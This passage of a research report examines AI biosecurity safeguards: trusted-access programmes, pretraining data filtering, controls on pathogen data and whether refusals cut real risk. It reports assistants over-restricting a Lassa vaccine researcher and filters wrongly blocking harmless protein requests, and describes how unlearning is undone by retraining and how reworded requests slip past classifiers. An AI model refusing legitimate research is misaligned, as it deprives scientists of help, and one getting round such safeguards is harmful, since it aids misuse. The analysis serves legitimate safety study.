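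Anthropic developed its programme with the US government and announced on 27 August that it had enrolled the first participants. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more partners in the US and abroad. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*, offers to notify people if their organisation may be eligible, so unaffiliated researchers may have trouble getting access.

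Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs launched a bioresilience programme in July. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports more than 15 partnerships, meant to help governments and scientists prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

The companies don't give enrolment numbers. Anthropic refers to "a set of vetted organizations" and OpenAI to "select institutions", so outsiders can't tell what share of biologists has access or how many applicants the companies turn down.

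In August, Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted seats on its ordinary subscriptions. The offer was open to any academic or nonprofit laboratory whose principal investigator passes a check, but the seats did not give access to the strongest models for biology.

### What approved scientists can do

The protein designs by Mythos 5.1 mentioned in the previous section are the best evidence of what scientists could gain from access. Nearly 50% of the designs bound their targets, compared with a typical 10–15%. To get ten that bind, a team would need to make and test about 80 designs at a success rate of 12.5%, but only about 20 at a rate near 50%.

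On three targets, the designs also bound about ten times more tightly than the best entries in public competitions run by Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins. Tighter binding lets a drug work at a lower dose. One of the three was a surface protein of Nipah virus, a dangerous pathogen. A filter that reacted to the name of the target would block this work, even though a binder to such a protein is a possible starting point for a treatment. (For Nipah, Anthropic compared its designs only with others aimed at the same part of the protein. An outside entry aimed at a different part did about as well as Claude's best.)

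Anthropic reported the results, but outside laboratories made the measurements. Adaptyv Bio tested designs by two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and found that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. Adaptyv sells such testing and presented the work as a showcase, so it has a commercial interest in the results, but binding measurements depend less on opinion than most AI evaluations do.

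The gap between 50% and 10–15% overstates what an unapproved scientist loses, because that scientist can use other AI models. Opus 4.8 was generally available, and so is Opus 5.5. On a newer protein-design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. Much of the skill therefore exists in a model that anyone can use, and the loss depends on how often Opus's safeguards intervene. A binder is also only the first step towards many kinds of drug, and the later steps take years.

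Hindustan Times describes a project in which about 2,000 agents running on GPT-Rosalind analysed data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, looking for clues to Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The analysis was fast, but the value of the clues depends on experiments that have yet to be done.

### Shared accounts and insiders

A company approves an organisation, but individuals use the account. An approved scientist might lend a password to a colleague, a thief might steal it, or a staff member might misuse the model. OpenAI tries to manage these risks through terms that require the organisation to control access, report problems quickly, and pay third-party claims that arise if someone uses its credentials in violation of the terms.

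These measures give institutions a reason to take care, and most large companies and universities already have similar ones for dangerous materials. They work less well against a trusted employee whose requests resemble those expected for the approved project. A compensation clause also offers little protection against a catastrophe, since no laboratory could pay for the damage from an epidemic.

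The total risk also grows with the number of users. Suppose each approved user has a one in 100,000 chance of attempting misuse in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is then about 1% with 1,000 users and about 39% with 50,000. Most attempts would presumably fail, but a company might still begin with a small group for this reason, even if it trusted every member.

### Scientists whose purpose nobody could determine

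Verifying a user's identity doesn't reveal their intent, as the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show. The cases ran from late 2025 to the middle of 2026 and involved working scientists and state-backed research groups. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes one in which a user affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. Other cases involved bird flu, poxviruses and toxic peptides from venom.

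All of these subjects have legitimate uses. Captopril came from research on venom peptides, and military institutes also work on vaccines. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the scientists' purposes were benign. Anthropic closed accounts because sensitive research had coincided with attempts to hide it. It restricted some other suspicious accounts to older and weaker models, which is a sensible compromise when the evidence is ambiguous. It also did not name the scientists or institutions, because naming them could have damaged legitimate research.

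Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports some scepticism about the disclosure. The cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon, but they do show that a real institutional affiliation can be weak evidence that giving someone access is safe. An institution's approval of a project offers no reassurance if the institution itself is the concern.

Defenders of trusted access can reply that it can be useful without detecting intent. An approved scientist has described a project in advance, so a reviewer can compare the requests with the description. This helps with harmless requests that add up to something hazardous, because the reviewer no longer judges each one in isolation. The scientist's name and employer are also known, so the scientist has more to lose than an anonymous user.

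If virologists can apply openly for access, hiding their research instead also becomes stronger grounds for suspicion. This doesn't hold for scientists whose country or institution is ineligible, who might hide ordinary research because they have no other way to get help with it.

### Researchers left outside

After a resurgence of Lassa fever, Nigeria's government called on scientists to develop vaccines against the virus. One vaccine researcher has described asking three AI assistants for help using the genetic diversity of the strains circulating in Nigeria to guide a vaccine's design. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and restricted their help. The third assistant, from another company, helped much more, and the researcher now has candidate designs ready for laboratory evaluation.

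This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish that the designs are good. The researcher was apparently using ordinary user accounts, so the restrictions may have followed the companies' policies. But the case shows who is likely to need an exception. The scientists with the strongest reason to study Lassa fever live where it spreads, and many work in institutions with little money for administration. The researcher supports safeguards and objects only to how unevenly they burden scientists.

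OpenAI's conditions are easier to meet for employers with administrative staff. A pharmaceutical company already has people who run background checks and review access rights, whereas a five-person university group may have nobody to do either. Anthropic's programme began with US organisations only.

Trusted access may make things worse for the people it excludes. In the earlier example, one request in 10,000 was misuse. If every user applied and the approved scientists moved to separate accounts, about one in 2,100 of the remaining requests would be misuse. The developer would then have a stronger reason to block everyone else, including legitimate researchers the programme had rejected. A programme also makes a strict public filter easier to defend, because the developer can say that professionals have another route.

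Anthropic's cybersecurity programme suggests a partial solution. Its lowest tier is open to small firms, and to individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, and the company aims to answer their applications within a few days. The middle tier excludes individuals and can take weeks, but qualifying organisations get lowest-tier access while they wait. A biology programme could accept a publication record and a local biosafety committee's approval in place of corporate controls, and give access only to the subjects that the named project needs.

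Giving more scientists access would increase the risk, as the calculation above shows. But access limited to a project on one disease adds less risk than general access, and such a project may be worth more to the public than another project at a well-equipped company.

Some exclusions reflect laws that companies can't change. Anthropic's rules for giving research credits to scientists exclude legal residents of several countries, including China, Iran, Russia and Sudan (but not Nigeria), and anyone whom US export controls bar from taking part. Those rules don't govern the verification programme, but similar laws could restrict it.

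### Companies as gatekeepers

Trusted access gives private companies a say in who may do certain kinds of research with the best tools. OpenAI grants access at its own discretion, so a scientist it rejects has no contractual right to access.

Anthropic also has interests in the field where it decides which scientists get more access. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and its own drug discovery programmes, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock and has built a laboratory for physical experiments, though a spokesperson said it is not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic decides whether to approve organisations that could become its competitors, and it may hold their research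 data for 30 days.

There is no sign that it has favoured its partners. Its head of life sciences says its drug programmes will focus on areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive, which should limit the overlap. But applicants currently can't check whether it treats them fairly. It would help to publish the criteria, the number of rejections and the reasons for them, and to let applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

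The companies can fairly reply that they know the most about what their models do and are responsible for it. Handing the decisions to a government would not remove every objection either. The US government helped design Anthropic's programme, and Anthropic restored an earlier Mythos model to some US organisations only after the government approved. Government involvement makes the process less private but also makes a foreign laboratory's access depend on American policy.

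Institutions that already review research could do part of the vetting. The Fink committee gave this role to biosafety committees in 2004. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to give these committees a stronger role, extend the agency's biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards, and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research. If a committee had approved a project, an AI company could verify the approval instead of judging the science itself. This would work best for laboratory research, because a committee that oversees biohazards may have no reason to review a purely computational project. Many countries may also lack such committees.

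### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that will receive trusted access from several companies. The lab will use advanced AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is committing £100 million of public money to it, according to the announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports a separate £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, though it mistakenly gives the sums in euros. The two sums make up the country's £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative.

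OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to provide" access to Gemini and its specialised science models, which is a weaker commitment. Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute biological AI models.

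The companies are contributing mostly in kind. Because they set the prices of their models, £100 million in credits probably costs them less than £100 million in cash. For biologists, access to models with looser safeguards may matter more than the credits, since they cannot get it just by paying.

The laboratory is also evidence that Anthropic's trusted access will not stay limited to American organisations. It builds on an existing national strategy that covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* cites recent outbreaks of Ebola, Marburg and Andes virus around the world. A general-purpose filter is most likely to obstruct scientists working on subjects like these.

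A public laboratory could also help smaller institutions if it takes responsibility for checking university partners and lets them use its access to the models. The government wants the laboratory to work with academic institutions in Britain and abroad, so a group studying Lassa fever might eventually be able to use the strongest models this way. But the companies would still control the models, and the laboratory's usefulness to its partners would depend on how freely the companies let it share access.

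## Leaving hazardous data out of training

Filters and trusted access work only while the developer hosts the model. Once people can download it, they can run copies without the filters, and the developer can't recall those copies. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with a downloadable model, because a model can't provide information it never learned.

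Leaving data out of training is less flexible than using a filter. A company can loosen a filter within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or lift it for one verified laboratory. When a developer leaves data out, the model lacks the corresponding ability for every user, including those with good reasons to need it, until someone trains it further. How much this hinders science depends on how much legitimate use the missing knowledge has.

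### Earlier attempts to remove knowledge

Early work tried to remove knowledge from models that had already learned it, an approach called unlearning. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which became a common test of unlearning methods. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons, so a low score suggests that a model also lacks the dangerous knowledge.

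Unlearning lowered the scores, but it apparently hid the knowledge without erasing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that modest further training could consistently undo the effects of existing methods, and that some methods also damaged other abilities.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered the data before training. They trained several language models from scratch, identical except for their data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The full filter had two stages:

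1. Keyword list. A language model extracted 6,178 terms from papers on the subjects of WMDP's biology questions. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them.
2. Classifier. A smaller model read the flagged documents and judged which ones really contained hazard-related knowledge.

The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. That came to 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, which used more scientific text. The weak version added the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of documents there. Even using both stages throughout added less than 1% to the computation required.

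| Training data | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25% on WMDP. With the options shown, the weak filter removed half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. With the options hidden, so that the model couldn't compare them, it removed most of the advantage, and the strong filter removed all of it. The general scores barely changed. (The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test of reading comprehension.)

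The version with the options hidden is probably the better measure of knowledge. On the full WMDP biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but the remaining questions may still contain some clues.

The filter worked even though it was very imprecise. On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Hazard-related text is much rarer on the web than in that test set, so most of the documents the strong filter removed were probably harmless. A random sample of the list's terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics".

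Wrongly removing a harmless document from training data probably does less damage than wrongly blocking a harmless request. A scientist whose question is blocked gets no answer, but a model can usually learn the missing document's facts from others. EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, concludes in its shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

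### What the usefulness tests left out

That conclusion may not hold for specialists. O'Brien and colleagues tested ordinary biology with MMLU's high-school and college questions and reported only minor effects on general knowledge. They excluded virology and medical genetics from the biology test because those subjects overlapped with WMDP. This made sense for testing whether filtering harms unrelated knowledge, but it left out the fields that filtering is most likely to harm.

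WMDP has the same problem in reverse. One of its categories is research on the modified viruses used in gene therapy, where the study counts a lower score as a gain in safety but a gene therapist would see a loss. BioTIER's scoring of dual-use prompts had much the same effect.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced documents that scored above a threshold, so the filtered and unfiltered models learned from the same number of examples. Filtering lowered the model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its advantage over guessing. Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, other exam subjects, code and prose did not fall significantly.

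The effect was small in absolute terms, partly because the unfiltered model contained little knowledge of these subjects. Chen and colleagues also found a trade-off like the one for filters on requests. When they set the threshold too aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. A milder threshold avoided a measurable loss but left most of the hazardous knowledge in the model.

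Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to tell in advance which filter will work. One classifier did best at sorting artificial documents that a language model had written for the purpose. But when they added it to their filter for real training data, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

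### Whether the results apply to larger models

O'Brien and colleagues' models were weak even for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of WMDP's biology questions right. A leading model is trained on far more text and might infer missing facts from related ones.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards, filtering meant that learning medicine took 7,000 times as much computing power. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models performed about as well in biology as their general ability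 would predict, although OpenAI had reduced the biological material in their training data.

These results may be compatible, since OpenAI didn't publish exactly what it removed. Its filter may have been narrower, or the biology tests may have depended more on general reasoning than on the missing facts. Nobody has published a comparison of two leading models that differ only in whether their developers filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. It would be expensive, but a company that already trains several versions of a model could include it.

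### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering was much harder to reverse than unlearning. They trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related papers, and the models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. The best competing method, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, failed far sooner. It failed even after further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles, so an ordinary user could remove it by accident.

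O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that an attacker who could manage 100 steps could probably manage many more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power. Creating the WMDP questions and the accompanying paper collections cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. If so, filtering would do more to stop an amateur than a well-funded group.

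### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can also use information it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, because they could still read and reason about the facts that filtering had removed.

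For a downloadable model this is a weakness, since the developer can't control what people put in the prompt. It may be a modest weakness because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can already find the right document could read it without a model's help. But a model can explain a difficult paper or combine several, so it would still be of some help to a novice.

The same result is an advantage for a model that a company runs as a service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The public model would then have little to disclose even if its other safeguards failed, and a verified virologist would still get informed answers. At least for language models, then, leaving data out of training need not permanently deny it to everyone.

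Pairing a filtered model with a good database needs testing on real work. Answering a question about a single abstract is much easier than troubleshooting an experiment, where an expert draws on years of background knowledge without looking it up. The filtered model might find facts as well as an unfiltered one but be noticeably worse at judging which facts matter.

### What Evo 2's developers left out

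The DNA model Evo 2 is free to download. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They wanted to keep an open model from spreading the ability to design or manipulate human viruses.

They checked the effect in three ways. The model predicted the genetic sequences of these viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with how well the mutated proteins worked in experiments. When testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random.

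Evo 2 kept its abilities in areas outside the excluded data. With some additional training, a system based on it classified variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, better than earlier methods. The training data still included viruses that infect bacteria, and some doctors use these viruses to treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The New York Times (2026) reports that researchers built 285 virus genomes designed with an Evo model, and that 16 of them produced working viruses, some of which multiplied faster than their natural relative.

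The exclusion covered much more than the worst hazard. The developers were mainly worried about human disease, but plant scientists who study crop viruses also lost the model's help. Brian Hie, one of the developers, told The New York Times that the team wanted to be "extra careful". The broader exclusion works like the safety margin in a request filter.

Virologists lose more when this data is left out, because defending against viruses requires knowing what their mutations do. *Deep Mutational Scanning of Viral Glycoproteins and Their Host Receptors* describes how laboratory measurements of thousands of mutations help researchers design vaccines and antibody treatments and anticipate which mutations would make a treatment fail. Computer models can extend such work to viruses that few laboratories study. *In Silico Saturation-Mutagenesis-Based Genomic Mutation Risk Assessment for Enterovirus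 B* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) assesses mutations in a common group of viruses that cause meningitis and other diseases, mainly in children. There is no vaccine or antiviral drug for these viruses, so early warning is especially valuable.

*Vaccine and infectious disease informatics* reports that AI is already used in practice for this defensive work, both to design vaccines and to predict how antibodies will respond. The ability to predict a mutation's effect is dual-use because it could help someone update a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous, and leaving out the data removes both uses.

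It isn't clear how much defenders lost in Evo 2's case. Some can use more specialised models, and a version trained on human viruses might not have been accurate enough to guide a vaccine. The protection is incomplete. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson used a test called BioRiskEval and found that some of the excluded capability can return, although it remained too weak and unreliable for easy misuse.

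### The proposal to control new pathogen data

Leaving hazardous data out of a model's training protects less if the same data are freely available elsewhere. In February 2026 the journal *Science* published a proposal by Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues to control access to the data. It would restrict what the proposal calls "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", according to the news outlet Newsmax. Existing data would stay public.

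Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by an overlapping group, that 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Axios reported, less precisely, that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the proposed framework. The endorsement is substantial support for the principle, but it doesn't show that the researchers all agree on the details.

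The companion paper sorts data into five levels:

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General genetic and structural data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
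| 4 | Data on more dangerous variants of viruses that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening, in a secure computing environment |

This band is a small part of biology, but level 1 alone could cover most new genome data on human, animal and plant viruses. A virologist might need permission for routine work, though the checks at that level would be fairly light. Bloomfield and colleagues say the final rules could also depend on the quantity of data, which might exempt small studies.

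The idea that governance and scientific progress are compatible comes from experience with health records. Governments in the United States and Europe already control access to identifiable patient data, and according to the *Science* proposal, scientists broadly accept this. In England's OpenSAFELY system, for example, approved researchers submit code to be run on the records but never receive the records, and staff check the results before release. Medical research has continued under such rules, which is good evidence that restricted data can still be useful.

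The analogy is weaker in other respects. Patients expect confidentiality, whereas virologists are used to sharing genomes freely, and outbreak response often depends on that sharing. A study of health records usually produces a few statistics that staff can check, but an AI model trained on restricted data is much harder to check and may retain some of the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from exporting models trained on the most hazardous data. They acknowledge that existing secure systems have not handled large-scale AI training.

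Even the health precedent has caused delays. Committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues cite these complaints and propose an independent Pathogen Data Board, firm deadlines and a right of appeal. They want the rules to cover private companies as well as government-funded scientists.

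They also want objective rules, and criticise earlier policies for asking scientists what they could "reasonably anticipate". But each of their own restricted levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something. They treat these definitions as a first draft, which the board would turn into lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until it does, the proposal has the same weakness that Imperiale and Casadevall found in the definition of dual-use research of concern.

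### Objections from supporters of open science

Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* summarises the case for openness. Many scientists think biological AI helps defenders more than attackers, because the same tools can speed up work on antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. Making and testing a pathogen is still difficult, even with a model's predictions. Researchers with little money also depend on open software to study the diseases around them.

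The point about physical difficulty is sound, but it applies to the present. Pannu told Axios that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, and that the worst outcomes are worth preventing even without knowing when they might become possible. Timing matters more for data than for most safeguards, since nobody can withdraw a dataset after others have copied it. There is still little good data linking a pathogen's genes to traits such as transmissibility, which reduces the present danger and makes it relatively easy to introduce controls now.

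In the interviews described in *Virologist Opinions* (2025), many virologists were sceptical about both the near-term risks and the near-term benefits of biological AI tools. If they are right, controls would currently do little to reduce harm or hold back benefits. Many also expected to change their minds as the technology matured, so the interviews support revisable rules more than they support having no rules.

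The objection about poorer researchers is harder to answer. The *Science* proposal says that governments should make sure biosecurity rules don't exclude these researchers, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared secure platform that small laboratories could use. But the platform might charge fees to support its running costs, and an American platform might not admit a laboratory in Nigeria. The countries with the most reason to study a dangerous virus would need a say in who may use data about it, especially if they supplied the samples.

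Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing can then save many lives. However, someone has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and sharing may be most valuable in the first days, before anyone has decided. A safer rule would open the data automatically when a health agency reports an unusual cluster of cases, and let officials restrict them again later. Some sensitive data would still become permanently public, which may be an acceptable tradeoff.

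*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes American biological data as highly siloed and poorly interoperable, and proposes managed access as part of the remedy. Even openly available data are of little use if every laboratory records them differently. If access controls came with common standards and a reliable platform, some scientists might end up with more usable data than they have now.

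### When exclusion keeps a model useful

Leaving data out of training barely reduces a model's scientific usefulness when the material has almost no legitimate use, as with the top tier that BioTIER's designers want developers to exclude. The loss is also small when the model can do without the facts until a trusted user supplies them. This is often true of language models, because they can read a document in the prompt. The main risk to their usefulness is a filter so broad that it weakens their knowledge of a whole field, such as virology.

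Biological foundation models usually can't make up for excluded data with a document in the prompt, because their skill comes from patterns across very large numbers of sequences. A model trained without human viruses is still useful for cancer genetics or for designing viruses that attack bacteria, but it is little help to a team updating a vaccine. A more precise filter wouldn't solve this problem, because the vaccine team needs the same data that the filter is meant to exclude.

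For such models, a developer could publish a version trained without the hazardous data and keep a second version, trained on the full dataset, in a secure environment for approved virologists. That would preserve most of the benefit to science if the developer could afford to maintain both. The restricted version would still depend on trusted access, so a vaccine researcher at a small institution could find it as hard to get approved as for a language model.

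## Whether refusals reduce real-world risk

Blocked questions, identity checks and missing training data all hinder legitimate users. They are justified only if they make harm less likely, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. A refusal prevents harm only if the answer would have been correct, the person could have acted on it, and no other source would have supplied it. In the decision rule introduced earlier, these conditions determine r, the share of the expected harm that a block prevents.

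### Whether the answer would have worked

A model that answers a hazardous question may get it wrong. BioTIER records only whether the response contains the requested information, and the language models that Mahato tested were unreliable at rating how much practical detail an answer contained.

Proteins allow a partial check, because software can assess a designed sequence without anyone making it. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, used such software to audit 32 language models. Their test, SPIKE-Bench, consists of 631 requests to design toxic proteins. A response counts as a predicted risk only if it passes three stages:

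1. The model complies with the request.
2. Protein-modelling software finds that the sequence resembles natural toxins.
3. A classifier predicts that the protein is toxic.

The share of requests that passed all three stages ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%. Its rank correlation with the refusal rate was −0.05, practically zero. Ten models refused nothing, yet their predicted risk ranged from 0% to 24.4%, mainly because some could not produce a plausible protein.

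Refusals limit a model's predicted risk because a refused request fails at the first stage. A model that refuses 90% of requests can't have a predicted risk above 10%, and the five models that refused more than 90% all scored 1.1% or less. But among the other 27, those that refused more tended to have a higher predicted risk. The more capable models refused somewhat more often, but their answers were also more likely to pass the later stages.

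Models can't be ranked by risk from their refusal rates alone, but a given model still becomes less risky when it refuses more. One model refused 42.3% of the requests and had a predicted risk of 24.1%, while another refused none and had a predicted risk of 24.4%. The first model produced a passing sequence for about 42% of the requests it answered. If it would have done equally well on the rest, refusing reduced its predicted risk from 42% to 24%.

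These are software predictions, and nobody made the proteins. The toxicity classifier uses only the proportions of amino acids in a sequence, so some of the proteins that passed might be harmless or impossible to produce.

### A classifier that spares most protein design

Quan and colleagues also built BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier that screens requests before they reach the model. They trained it on 300 requests for toxins and 300 for harmless proteins, none from SPIKE-Bench. It blocked 98.9% of the SPIKE-Bench requests and reduced the predicted risk to 0.5% or less for every model. It wrongly blocked 1% of a set of 300 harmless protein requests, whereas a general-purpose filter blocked 11.3% of them and missed more of the toxin requests.

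A J of about 0.98 is far higher than any model achieved on BioTIER or RefusalBench, but the task was easier because all the harmless requests were for non-toxic proteins. The test therefore did not measure how the classifier treats researchers who study toxins to develop drugs, as the inventors of captopril did. The classifier would probably block many of them.

Testing a classifier on only a narrow set of harmless requests can be misleading. A comparison classifier with the same training examples as BioSafe-Guard, but no earlier training on biomedical text, wrongly blocked just 0.7% of the harmless protein requests, so a developer who tested only on those would have had no reason to prefer BioSafe-Guard. But when Quan and colleagues put the comparison classifier in front of a leading model, the model's score on a biology exam fell from 94.0% to 55.5%, compared with 93.2% with BioSafe-Guard.

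High scores on undisguised requests may also overstate the protection. BioSafe-Guard's detection rate fell to 92% on requests the researchers had rewritten to be harder to recognise.

### Two studies of novices

Even a correct answer is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. Two studies from February 2026 tested what novices could do with language models, and their results seem to conflict:

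| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Questions and design tasks from eight benchmarks, up to 13 hours each |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | On |
| Main result with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | About 17% accuracy |
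| Main result without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |

A co-author of the laboratory trial explained why it was run in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do the laboratory work.

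In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from three companies. The tasks represented the stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction apart from safety training and a short course on using language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

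Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. On growing cells, the easiest core task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

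So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result still surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the group with models would finish and 12% of the other group. The organisation that ran the trial, Active Site, concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect (summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*).

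*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on computer-based tasks. On a test of practical virology, novices with language models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts with internet access 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose about three-and-a-half-fold.

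Safeguards did not seem to hinder the participants who had access to models, since 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. This figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, so it counts anyone who didn't mention a difficulty as not having had one. Some of the benchmarks also leave out explicitly hazardous material, which makes refusals less likely. The study is good evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 did little to restrict dual-use help, but several companies have since made theirs much stricter.

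Scale Labs, which helped run the study, suggests that plausible but incorrect answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The study did not compare the two approaches. Giving false answers would also harm science, because biologists might act on them. In the earlier example of rare misuse, answering falsely instead of refusing would mislead users on 526 legitimate requests for each hazardous one.

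### How both results can be true

The most likely reason the laboratory gains were smaller is that a lack of knowledge caused most of the failures in the computer study but not in the laboratory. Safeguards can't explain the difference, because the laboratory trial had its safety classifiers switched off. The two studies also used models from roughly the same generation.

Participants in the laboratory study had up to 156 hours to search for instructions and watch demonstrations, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many still failed because they lacked the manual skill or could not tell what had gone wrong. The questions in the computer study were hard to answer by searching, so models gave novices help that the internet group could not easily get. The one task on which models did not raise scores fits this explanation. It was a virology design task for which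 everyone received the key scientific paper, and novices scored 53% with models and 58% without them.

Novices also struggled to recognise bad answers. In one laboratory task, models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. In the computer study, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. The two studies therefore measured how much help these novices got from the models, and a more skilled user might have got more.

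The size of the gain limits how much a refusal can achieve. If access to a model multiplies a person's chance of success by U, and no other source offers the same help, then a perfect refusal prevents a share of the harm equal to

r = 1 − 1/U.

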